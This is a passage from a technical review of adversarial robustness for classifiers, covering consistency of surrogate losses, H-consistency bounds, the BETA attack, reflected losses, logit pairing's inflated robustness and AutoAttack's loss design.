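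The constant comes from balancing two ways a classifier can make an adversarial error that the optimal attack misses. If the score at the attacked point is clearly on the right side, the worst loss within the budget must be well above the loss at that point. If the score is right but close to zero, the expected loss on the attacked data must be well above the minimum. Frank chose the border between "clearly" and "close" so that the two cases contribute equally to the bound. The result is probably not the best possible, since it gives a K of 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss, for which the direct bound gives 1.

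Massart's condition has to hold after the attack, so checking the original data is not enough. In the earlier example where the probability of +1 jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at zero, the original data satisfy the condition with a = 1/4. But no gap separates the two sides of the jump, so an adversary with any positive budget can mix inputs from both sides until the labels are equally likely, and convex losses fail. If classifiers can reach zero adversarial risk, the condition holds after the attack with a = 1/2. For cases between these two, Frank leaves open which properties of the original data are enough.

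Often the probabilities after the attack come arbitrarily close to 1/2 without being exactly 1/2 at more than a negligible set of points. Two overlapping Gaussian classes behave this way at small budgets. Convex losses are then still consistent, but no positive a works. Frank's general bound for this case depends on H(z), the probability that an attacked point has a probability of +1 within z of 1/2, rounded up where necessary to make H concave. For the hinge loss and an excess surrogate risk of r, the bound on the excess adversarial risk is

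r + 6·√(−2e·H·ln(2H)), with H evaluated at r/6,

as long as H is below about 0.18. The square root makes this far weaker than a linear bound. Take two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart and a budget of 0.2. Frank's estimate for this case is that H(z) is at most 16z. To guarantee an adversarial risk within one percentage point of the lowest possible, the excess hinge risk would then have to be about 0.00000001, which no training run could verify. The truth may be much better than the guarantee. Frank attributes part of the factor of 6 to the method of proof, and leaves open how close any of the bounds are to the best possible.

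### What these losses cost

The ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid are not convex, and they are also flat, or nearly flat, where the model is badly wrong. The ρ-margin loss has a slope of zero at every negative margin, so a training image contributes nothing to the gradient if the attack makes the model misclassify it. At the start of training, the attack succeeds on almost every image, so there is hardly any gradient to follow.

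The size of the shift in the shifted sigmoid is adjustable. The table compares the constant in the linear bound for arbitrary data with the size of the slope at a margin of −2. The constants for the shifted sigmoids come from Frank's bound, and the one for the ρ-margin loss comes from the direct bound.

| Loss | Constant for any distribution | Slope at a margin of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | none | 0.88 |
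| Sigmoid shifted by 0.2 | 53 | 0.090 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 11 | 0.045 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 3 | 5.8 | 0.007 |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0 |

A larger shift gives a better guarantee and a weaker gradient on the inputs that most need correcting.

A loss can satisfy the theorem without being flat for negative margins. One example equals max(0, 1 − m) for margins of zero and above, and 1 − m/10 for negative margins, so it keeps a slope of magnitude 0.1 however wrong the answer is. At even odds, a score of 1 has an expected loss of 0.55, which is below φ(0) = 1, so the loss is adversarially consistent, with a K of about 5.8. It is still not convex, and the theorem does not establish whether gradient descent would minimize it effectively.

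A loss with a good guarantee must also be hard to minimise. Suppose an algorithm could always find a halfspace whose ρ-margin risk is within 0.1 of the lowest that any halfspace can reach. Multiplying a halfspace's scores by a large number brings its ρ-margin risk close to its error rate, so on data that some halfspace classifies with 99% accuracy, the algorithm would find one with at least 89%. The hardness result for noisy labels shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP, even without an adversary. Minimising the ρ-margin risk is therefore hard in the worst case, just as minimising the error rate is. Good results are still possible on easier data. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) proves better guarantees on the robust accuracy of halfspaces for adversarial training with a non-convex, sigmoid-shaped loss than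 with convex losses.

Allowing any measurable function is another strong assumption. The proof of the ρ-margin bound sets every score to ρ or −ρ, with a sudden jump between them, and a network with a limited number of weights may not be able to reproduce this. If so, the network cannot reach the lowest risk in the theorem, and we may learn little about the best available network from a bound on the distance to that risk. Guarantees for restricted families of classifiers need separate proofs.

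These theorems also do not cover errors that come from having only a finite sample. They apply to the training set, which is itself a distribution, and to the population it came from, but they do not connect the two. Frank lists this connection as an open problem. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses optimal transport to derive central limit theorems for adversarial training. The theorems are also still restricted to two classes, although *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies the limits of robustness with more classes.

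### Have the losses been tried?

Frank and Niles-Weed's consistency paper and Frank's paper on rates report no experiments. Bao and colleagues compared a shifted ramp loss with a shifted hinge loss on linear classifiers, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Under the best classifier for the ramp loss, 1.2% of the points lay within 0.1 of the decision boundary, compared with 10.4% for the hinge loss. The ramp classifier made more errors than the hinge classifier without an attack, but fewer under attack. The theory predicts this pattern, since the hinge loss allows scores near zero where the labels are uncertain.

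Small linear problems avoid the optimisation difficulty, however. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) uses a grid search to find the best linear classifier in its simulations, which include a ramp and a sigmoid shifted by 0.2 and a ρ-margin loss. A grid search does not need a gradient, so it works even where the loss is flat. A network with millions of weights has to be trained using gradients. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) therefore replaces the ρ-margin loss, which is not convex, with a smooth loss derived from it that is easier to optimise.

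## What guarantees hold for linear models and neural networks?

In practice, training searches a restricted family H, such as linear classifiers or networks of one architecture. Minimizing a loss that is consistent over all measurable functions can still produce a poor member of H.

Suppose 80% of the inputs are at x = 1 with the label +1, the other 20% are at x = 10 with the label −1, and H contains only the classifiers f(x) = wx. A positive w misclassifies 20% of the inputs and a negative w misclassifies 80%. Without an adversary, the logistic loss is consistent, but its minimum within H is at w = −0.13. The scores at x = 10 are ten times as large, so errors there add more to the loss, and minimizing it yields the classifier with four times the error. Minimizing the worst-case logistic loss under a budget of 0.5 also yields a negative w. The general bound on the error rate still holds,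 but the logistic risk of 0.66 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 95%.

A more useful guarantee is H-consistency. A surrogate is H-consistent if, for every sequence in H whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum over H, the target risk also approaches its minimum over H. H-calibration is the corresponding condition at each input.

### Linear classifiers

Bao and colleagues studied classifiers f(x) = w·x whose weight vector has length 1, for inputs of length at most 1 and an ℓ2 budget ε below 1. The adversary can shift the score by up to ε in either direction. If the score is between −ε and ε, the adversary can cause a misclassification whichever label is true. When both labels are equally likely, the expected adversarial zero-one loss is therefore 1 for scores in this range and 1/2 for scores outside it.

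They considered losses of the margin at the unaltered input, which need no search for a perturbation during training. Convex losses fail because a score of zero minimises them at even odds. Some bounded, non-convex losses pass. For these, φ(s) + φ(−s) never rises as s moves away from zero, and the test is whether

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(1) + φ(−1).

The test is whether, when both labels are equally likely, the largest available score has a lower expected loss than any score the adversary can reverse. With ε = 0.1, a sigmoid shifted by 0.2 passes narrowly. Its loss summed over the two labels is 1.079 at the largest score and at least 1.099 at any score the adversary can reverse. The ρ-margin loss passes whenever ρ is greater than ε.

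The published paper used the wrong definition of calibration. It compared the expected loss at an input with the lowest value that any classifier achieves at any input, instead of at the same one. For example, if an input's norm is less than ε, the adversary can flip the prediction of every classifier in the family, so the lowest possible loss there is 1, but the published definition compared the loss with 1/2. In a corrigendum, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) switched to the standard definition and found that their main results still held with minor changes.

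### ReLU units and networks with one hidden layer

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* extends the analysis to generalised linear models, g(w·x) + b, where g is continuous and never decreases, and to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It also shows that no supremum-based convex loss is H-calibrated if H contains the zero function and, for every input, one classifier that predicts +1 for all perturbations within the budget and another that predicts −1 for all of them.

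These proofs use uniform calibration, which requires a single tolerance δ to work for every input and every label probability. A loss that fails this requirement might still be useful. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) lets δ depend on the input and the label probability, and proves that convex losses still fail. It also removes the requirement for unlimited weights or biases from some of the positive results.

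| Family | Convex losses | ρ-margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, w·x with weights of length 1 | Not calibrated | Calibrated if ρ > ε |
| One ReLU unit with a free bias, max(0, w·x) + b | Not calibrated | Calibrated if ρ > ε |
| Network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and unlimited output weights | Not calibrated | Supremum-based version calibrated |

### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is defined separately at each input, as if we could choose the best classifier in H for that input alone. A linear classifier has to use the same direction for every input, so minimizing the surrogate may lead to a different compromise between inputs than minimizing the adversarial zero-one loss, even if the two losses agree at each input.

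*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* proves that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers with weights of length 1. Taking the worst case of a continuous loss φ that never increases with the margin, within a perturbation budget ε, does not help, because for these classifiers the result is φ(y·f(x) − ε), which is also a continuous loss of the margin.

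A simulation in the paper shows the failure. The inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the budget is 0.71. Inputs in the right half have the label +1, and those in the lower left quarter have the label −1. In the upper left quarter, the label is −1 with probability 3/4. The best classifier under attack points at 45° and has an adversarial risk of 50%. Minimizing the hinge, logistic, shifted ramp or shifted sigmoid loss gave a direction of about 7° or 8° and a risk of about 52.6%. The shifted ramp and shifted sigmoid losses are calibrated here and the other two are not, but calibration made almost no difference to the risk.

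Even the best classifier under attack is wrong on every input in the upper left and lower right quarters, because they all lie close enough to its boundary for the adversary to cause an error. The surrogate losses still vary with the scores in those quarters, so the inputs there pull the solution towards 0°, the best direction without an adversary. Bao and colleagues miscalculated the lowest adversarial risk in an earlier simulation, which made the calibrated losses seem to succeed.

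Consistency does hold under two further conditions. H must contain classifiers whose adversarial risk is zero or arbitrarily close to it, and it must contain a classifier that attains the lowest surrogate risk over all functions. The second condition is easy to violate. In another simulation, the two classes lie on vertical line segments 0.109 to the right and left of the vertical axis, and the budget is 0.1. A linear classifier with a vertical boundary withstands every attack. Minimizing the same four losses nevertheless gave classifiers with boundaries tilted by more than 75° and adversarial risks between 7% and 8%. Minimizing a ρ-margin loss with a suitable ρ gave the perfect classifier.

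The supremum-based logistic loss is consistent on data like these when any function is allowed, but not when the weights must have length 1. The perfect classifier has a worst-case margin of 0.009 on every input, so its worst-case logistic loss is about 0.69. Tilting the boundary by 77° gives most inputs much larger margins and lowers the average loss to about 0.52, but it also lets the adversary cause errors near the inner ends of the segments. If the weights could grow, the perfect classifier's loss would approach zero and the problem would disappear.

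### Does a score of zero count as an error?

The papers on H-calibration discussed so far count a score of zero as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object to this convention with an example that has one input and no adversary. The input takes each label with probability 1/2, so a score of zero minimises the expected value of any convex loss. If zero counts as an error for both labels, its expected zero-one loss is 1, while that of any other score is 1/2. No convex loss would then be consistent even for ordinary classification, which contradicts the classical theorem of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. If zero counts as a prediction of +1, its expected zero-one loss is 1/2 and there is no contradiction.

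The objection is correct, but most of the earlier results still hold. For linear classifiers with weights of length 1, convex losses fail whichever convention is used, because the adversary can move a score of zero to ε or −ε and so cause an error whichever label is correct.

The proofs for networks with one hidden layer do need a repair, because they rely on a network that outputs zero everywhere. Under the other convention, this network always predicts +1, which is as good as any other prediction at even odds. It can be replaced by a network with two ReLU units that computes (v·x)/n, where v is perpendicular to the input in question. As n grows, the scores near that input shrink to zero, but perturbations within the budget can still produce either sign, as in the earlier counterexamples to convex losses. Meunier and colleagues used the same idea to show that convex losses fail for linear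 classifiers with a bias.

The positive results also hold under the other convention for zero scores if the classifiers are continuous and have a freely adjustable bias. Adding a tiny constant to every score makes the zeros positive, so the lowest adversarial risk is the same under both conventions.

Meunier and colleagues considered it premature to study restricted families of classifiers under attack, because the link between calibration and consistency in such families was unclear even without an adversary.

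### H-consistency bounds

An H-consistency bound addresses this by including the missing link as an explicit term. Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced these bounds in 2022. For every classifier f in H, they state that

R_ε(f) − R_ε*(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H)) − M_ε(H).

Here R_ε*(H) and R_φ*(H) are the lowest adversarial and surrogate risks within H, and Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss. The terms M_φ(H) and M_ε(H) are the minimizability gaps of the surrogate and the adversarial zero-one loss. A loss's minimizability gap is its lowest risk within H minus the average, over inputs, of the lowest expected loss H can reach at each input separately. The gap is the extra risk from having to use one classifier for all inputs.

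In the opening example, the lowest logistic risk within H is 0.66. For either input alone, some w brings the logistic loss as close to zero as we like, so its gap is also 0.66. The zero-one loss has a gap of 0.20. At the exact minimum of the logistic risk, the bound for ordinary classification therefore allows an error rate up to 79 percentage points above the best in H, while the true excess is 60 points.

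When H contains all measurable functions, the gap is zero for ordinary classification but can be positive with an adversary. In the earlier example with inputs at 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.6, the lowest adversarial risk was 0.35. Treating each input separately would give 0.25, so the gap is 0.10.

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* states that the gaps are zero in most common cases. That is doubtful for image classifiers under attack. The labels of photographs are nearly certain, and a large network can presumably be made to classify any one photograph correctly under every perturbation within the budget. If so, the lowest loss at each input is about zero, and the gap is about equal to the lowest adversarial risk in the family. The gap is then close to zero only if a single network can withstand nearly every attack on nearly every image.

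A large gap makes the bound much less informative. M_φ(H) includes R_φ*(H) as a term, so the two cancel, and the corresponding terms for the adversarial risk cancel too. The bound then compares f with the best possible result at each input rather than with the best member of H. If the lowest loss at each input is zero, the bound reduces to R_ε(f) ≤ Γ(R_φ(f)), a kind of guarantee that adversarial training already had.

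The supremum-based ρ-margin loss avoids the problem for two classes if H allows scores of any size. The proof of its direct bound set every score to ρ or −ρ, which H may not allow. Multiplying a classifier's scores by a growing constant has the same effect in the limit, provided a score of zero counts as an error. The direct bound therefore still holds when the lowest risks are taken within H rather than over all functions. For any data, it covers linear classifiers with weight vectors of any length and networks with no limit on the size of their last-layer weights.

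The usual losses have no comparable fix. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a 2025 dissertation, shows that supremum-based convex losses and the supremum-based sigmoid loss have no non-trivial adversarial H-consistency bound, under mild assumptions that most hypothesis families in use satisfy. For ordinary classification, it also extends H-consistency bounds to families with bounded scores. Earlier proofs required H to contain classifiers that could give any input any score.

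The dissertation also proves that, for smooth margin-based losses in ordinary classification, the bound on excess error grows as the square root of the excess surrogate risk. This is why the logistic loss has a much weaker bound than the hinge loss.

A loss with a better bound can still produce a worse model. The mean absolute error, 1 minus the probability of the correct class, has a linear bound instead of a square-root one, but the bound includes a factor equal to the number of classes. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* reports that on CIFAR-100 without an adversary, a ResNet-34 reached 9.0% accuracy when trained with this loss and 70.9% when trained with cross-entropy. The paper attributes the low accuracy to both the factor of 100 and the difficulty of optimising the loss.

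### A smoother loss derived from the ρ-margin loss

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* also constructs a loss for robust training with many classes. Let mₖ(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of class k, and let m(x) be the list of these differences for all n − 1 wrong classes. A comp-sum loss has the form

Φ(Σ e^(−mₖ(x))), with Φ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ),

where τ is a parameter. At τ = 1, Φ(u) becomes ln(1 + u) and the loss is cross-entropy. At τ = 2 it is the mean absolute error.

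The construction replaces each exponential with the ρ-margin loss φ_ρ(mₖ) and takes the largest value within the budget. This worst-case loss has an H-consistency bound, but it is flat for badly wrong answers. The paper therefore derives an upper limit on it that is easier to minimise:

1. The slope of Φ is at most 1 and that of φ_ρ is at most 1/ρ in size. Moving from x to x′ therefore raises the loss by at most 1/ρ times the sum of the absolute changes in the score differences.
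2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(n − 1) times the Euclidean length of m(x′) − m(x).
3. At the clean input, φ_ρ(mₖ) is never greater than e^(−mₖ/ρ), so the exponential can take its place.

The result is the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss,

Φ(Σ e^(−mₖ(x)/ρ)) + ν · max over x′ of ‖m(x′) − m(x)‖₂, with ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ.

With τ = 1 and ρ = 1, the first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The loss then resembles TRADES, which also adds a penalty for unstable predictions, but the TRADES penalty measures the divergence between probabilities instead of the change in score differences.

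The guarantee has the form

R_ε(f) − R_ε*(H) ≤ C·(R_smooth(f) − R_ρ*(H) + M_ρ(H)) − M_ε(H),

where R_ρ*(H) and M_ρ(H) are the lowest risk and the gap of the worst-case loss built from φ_ρ. The family must treat all classes alike. For every input, it must also contain a classifier whose class scores keep the same order and stay at least ρ apart throughout the budget. According to the paper, linear models and neural networks satisfy this for some positive ρ.

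The paper gives the constant C as Φ(1), but this cannot be right in general. Suppose there are two classes and one input whose label is certain. A classifier that confidently misclassifies this input has an adversarial risk of 1 and a worst-case ρ-margin loss of Φ(1), and the minimum of each is zero. C must therefore be at least 1/Φ(1), which is 1.44 for τ = 1, and this correction weakens the guarantee only slightly.

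A more serious limitation is that the bound subtracts the lowest risk of the ρ-margin version, not of the smooth loss, so the right-hand side may be large even when the smooth loss reaches its minimum. For example, with a single input, two equally likely labels and τ = 1, the lowest smooth loss is ln 2, but the lowest ρ-margin version is half of that. With C = 1/ln 2, the bound then allows an excess adversarial risk of 1/2.

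The one-input counterexample to convex losses does have this excess, because the penalty vanishes as the scores shrink to zero. So the smooth loss is not adversarially consistent, even though the loss it was derived from has a linear bound.

### Comparison with TRADES

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* used wide residual networks, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and τ = 0.4, with no extra data. It used the same architectures and training procedure for both losses, so this comparison is better controlled than the original one between TRADES and adversarial training. The figures are averages over three runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. In the network names, the first number gives the count of convolutional layers and the second gives the widening factor.

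| Data | Network | Clean, TRADES | Clean, smooth loss | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, smooth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70-16 | 85.34% | 86.16% | 57.05% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34-20 | 85.21% | 85.59% | 56.70% | 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28-10 | 84.33% | 84.50% | 55.19% | 55.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70-16 | 60.56% | 63.10% | 29.93% | 31.05% |
| SVHN | 34-20 | 93.03% | 93.98% | 57.84% | 58.13% |

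The smooth loss improved robust accuracy by 0.60 to 0.72 points on CIFAR-10, 1.12 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.29 points on SVHN. Clean accuracy also rose in every case, so the gains did not come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. The differences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are well outside the variation between runs. The SVHN result is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.19 points for TRADES and 0.12 for the smooth loss.

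Under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin, the smooth loss had an advantage of 1.36 to 1.45 points on CIFAR-10, about twice its advantage under AutoAttack. About half of the apparent advantage under PGD therefore came from adversarial examples that PGD missed more often on the networks trained with the smooth loss.

These results support using the smooth loss for training but do not test its guarantee. The experiments set both ρ and ν to 1, whereas the derivation requires ν to be at least 3 for ten classes and almost 10 for a hundred. With ν = 1, the smooth loss can fall below the worst-case loss it is meant to bound. Repeating the CIFAR-10 runs with ν = 3 would show whether the loss that the theorem covers performs as well as the one that beat TRADES.

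## Should the attacker and the defender use the same loss?

In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises cross-entropy over perturbations, and the training step minimises it over weights. Robey and colleagues argue that the two steps need different losses. A defender can reduce the classification error by minimising an upper bound on it, such as cross-entropy divided by ln 2. But an attacker who raises an upper bound may not raise the error, because the network may still classify the perturbed input correctly.

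### High loss, right answer

Suppose a network has ten classes and the attacker can reach two points, A and B:

| Point | Correct class | Other classes | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 for one, 0.10 for each of the other eight | 2.21 | Right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 for one, 0 for the rest | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and fails, although an adversarial example was within reach.

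Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. With K classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost ln K, and a wrong one can have a cross-entropy as low as ln 2. For ten classes, a value between 0.69 and 2.30 therefore does not determine whether the prediction is correct. The upper limit is 4.61 for 100 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. For two classes, both limits equal ln 2, so an attacker who finds the highest cross-entropy also finds an error if there is one. The objection therefore does not affect the two-class theorems on consistency.

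With three classes, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can fail even if the classifier is linear and the search is perfect. In another example from Robey and colleagues, an input (x₁, x₂) has the class scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The attacker starts at (0, −1), where the first class is correct and leads by 1, and has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The highest cross-entropy within the budget is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the correct class still leads by 0.2. At (0.57, −0.43), the cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the third class leads by 0.13.

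The upper bound for adversarial training still holds when the attack finds the highest cross-entropy, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that training on a surrogate in this way voids all guarantees of robustness. But the bound can be loose, and the defender can train on the wrong point. In the ten-class example, the defender would train on A, which the network already classifies correctly, and the error at B might remain.

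### Why the margin is exact

Let s_k be the score of class k and y the correct class. The negative margin for a wrong class j is

M_j = s_j − s_y.

Ignoring ties, the network makes an error exactly when M_j is positive for some j. Suppose an attacker finds the largest value that any M_j takes within the budget. If that value is positive, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example. If it is negative, every M_j is negative throughout the budget, so no adversarial example exists. Maximising the negative margin therefore solves the attacker's original problem, and the negative margin has a useful gradient.

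The attacker can also take the two maximisations in either order. This means searching separately for each wrong class and keeping the best result, instead of following whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. In the linear example, M₃ is x₁ + x₂, which rises fastest along the diagonal. Moving 0.8 in that direction raises M₃ from −1 to 0.13 and reaches the adversarial example that the cross-entropy attack missed.

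The objective is exact, but finding the global maximum of M_j for a ReLU network is NP-hard in the worst case, and a gradient search may stop at a lower local maximum.

### The BETA attack

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". For an image with K possible classes, it works as follows:

1. For each wrong class j, start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take T gradient steps that increase M_j, using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop. After each step, project the point back into the budget and the valid pixel range.
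3. Compare the K − 1 results and return the perturbation with the largest negative margin.

In BETA training, the defender takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy at the perturbation the attack returned. The attacker and defender no longer have exactly opposed goals, so Robey and colleagues describe this as a non-zero-sum game. If the attack's search is perfect, the cross-entropy at the perturbation it finds, divided by ln 2, is still an upper bound on the adversarial zero-one loss, and it is never higher than the bound from standard adversarial training. In the ten-class example, the bound falls from 3.18 to 1.03, and the true adversarial zero-one loss is 1.

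With two classes, the change makes no difference in theory. The perturbation with the largest negative margin also has the highest logistic loss, so both kinds of training minimise the same quantity. BETA training therefore fails on the ball example too, because the defender's loss is still convex.

The separate searches take a lot of computation. With ten classes and ten steps, the attack needs 90 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for PGD. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would need 9,990. Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed version that uses more of this computation by training on the perturbations for all the wrong classes, giving more weight to those with larger negative margins.

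### What BETA achieves on CIFAR-10

BETA was nearly as strong as AutoAttack when used to test trained networks. Robey and colleagues ran both on nine of the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, at a budget of 8/255. BETA used 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack ran four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA, which was about five times faster on average.

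APGD-T, one of AutoAttack's four components, uses a different loss from BETA but also targets wrong classes separately. With the same 30 steps and one start, it matched BETA on one of the nine networks and slightly beat it on the other eight.

For training, they compared ResNet-18 networks at the checkpoint that did best on a held-out validation set and at the last checkpoint. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

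| Training | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

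Between its best and last checkpoints, the network from standard adversarial training lost 6.5 points of accuracy under PGD, a decline known as robust overfitting, while the network from ten-step BETA training lost 0.2. At the last checkpoint, BETA's lead over standard adversarial training was 5.6 points under PGD but 1.5 under APGD. APGD is usually the stronger attack, but it found fewer errors than PGD on the last checkpoints of two of the three baselines. BETA's lead is 4.7 points if each network is judged by the lower of its two accuracies, which is the more reliable figure.

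At their best checkpoints, ten-step BETA training and standard adversarial training were equally robust to APGD. Keeping the best checkpoint therefore gives the older methods most of the robustness of BETA training with far less computation, although ten-step BETA had higher clean accuracy.

Robey and colleagues attribute the stable robustness to their choice of attack loss. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss, because BETA also searches nine times as many perturbations. A fairer control would run the same nine searches but train on the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy.

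### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proposed a similar approach for two classes. The defender minimises the logistic loss of the margin m, and the attacker maximises its reflection, −ln(1 + e^m), which is a lower bound on the zero-one loss.

The logistic loss and its reflection both fall as the margin rises, so the same perturbation is worst for both. But at a margin of 10, where the network is confidently right, the slope has a magnitude of about 0.00005 for the logistic loss and nearly 1 for its reflection. The PGD algorithm that Mianjy and Arora analyse takes steps proportional to the gradient, so with the logistic loss it barely leaves its starting point.

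They measured the effect on a normally trained network that told the digits 0 and 1 apart. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1 and the ℓ2 budget was 2.

| Attack | Error found with the logistic loss | Error found with the reflected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step (FGSM) | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Repeated sign steps (BIM) | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, PGD with the logistic loss missed nearly nine tenths of the adversarial examples that it found with the reflected loss. The sign-based attacks did not change with the loss because they use only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which is the same for both losses when there are two classes.

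The steeper slope also made a convergence proof possible. Mianjy and Arora studied networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which output αz instead of zero for negative z. They proved that PGD on the reflected loss finds an effective attack whenever some perturbation causes an error by a clear enough margin. The attack's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Except for linear classifiers, the guarantee does not hold if the best attack only just changes the label. They also proved that training against this attack yields a robust network of any width, but only on data that a linear classifier could separate with a gap larger than the perturbation budget.

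To extend the reflected loss to more than two classes, one must choose which wrong class to target. Mianjy and Arora used the most likely one and gave an example where this fails. An input (x₁, x₂) has the scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and the attacker starts at (1, 0), where the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The second class is the most likely wrong one, but its score is always half that of the first, so no small change can give it the highest score. Raising x₂ by 0.3 gives the third class a score of 3, so the attack succeeds. BETA would find this attack because it tries every class.

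On CIFAR-10, changing the attack loss during training made almost no difference. With 32 attack steps and a budget of 8/255, networks trained with the ordinary and reflected losses reached 48.9% and 48.8% robust accuracy. On the two digits, even the PGD attack that had failed badly as a test worked well in training. A network trained against it under the ℓ∞ budget had an error of at most 0.5% under every ℓ∞ attack. A weak attack loss seems to do more harm in measuring robustness than in training for it.

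### Logit pairing

The best-known case of inflated measurements involves logits, a network's class scores before the softmax. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a term to the training loss that pushes the logits of two images together. The two images are a clean image and its attacked version in adversarial logit pairing, or two clean images in clean logit pairing, which therefore needs no attack during training. A third variant, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

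In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) repeated the tests with larger steps, more steps, and many random restarts. The figures below are for MNIST with a budget of 0.3.

| Training | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
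| Adversarial logit pairing, clean training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Nearly all the apparent robustness of the two methods that need little computation disappeared, while adversarial training lost about seven percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the accuracy under attack of the network trained with logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. Adversarial logit pairing did better, but it added little to adversarial training, and Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gain was real. They also cite other researchers' attack that cut the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6%.

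When they plotted the cross-entropy around individual images, they found that logit pairing and squeezing had created many local peaks where PGD could get stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 restarts reached a loss of 2.30, which guarantees an error with ten classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that a network trained with adversarial logit pairing had small gradients near the starting image. The penalty made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them.

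Mosbach and colleagues kept the same loss and improved only the search, so this case shows that a loss can guide a gradient search well on one network and poorly on another. A defence that changes the scores can therefore also change the quality of the test. The case does not show that cross-entropy has the wrong maximum.

### How AutoAttack's losses help

AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks, and it counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

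- APGD-CE maximises cross-entropy.
- APGD-T targets wrong classes one at a time, using a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

The untargeted DLR loss is

−(s_y − the highest score of any other class) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎),

where s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin. The loss is therefore negative for a right answer and positive for a wrong one, apart from ties, so its maximum is an adversarial example whenever one exists.

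The denominator keeps the DLR loss from depending on the scale of the scores. Suppose the scores are 4, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.066 and the DLR loss is −0.75. If a defender scales up the last layer so that the scores become 40, 10 and 0, every prediction stays the same and the DLR loss is still −0.75. But the cross-entropy drops to about 10⁻¹³, small enough for rounding errors to make its gradient inaccurate. The plain margin grows tenfold, which matters for an attack whose steps depend on the size of the gradient.

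Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) directly compare attack losses on three ResNet-18 networks in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. They report robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The minimum-margin attack, which comes from other researchers, maximises a margin-based objective.

| Data and budget | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Minimum-margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
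| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.39% | 57.61% | 56.01% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 33.55% | 28.85% | 27.90% | 27.68% |
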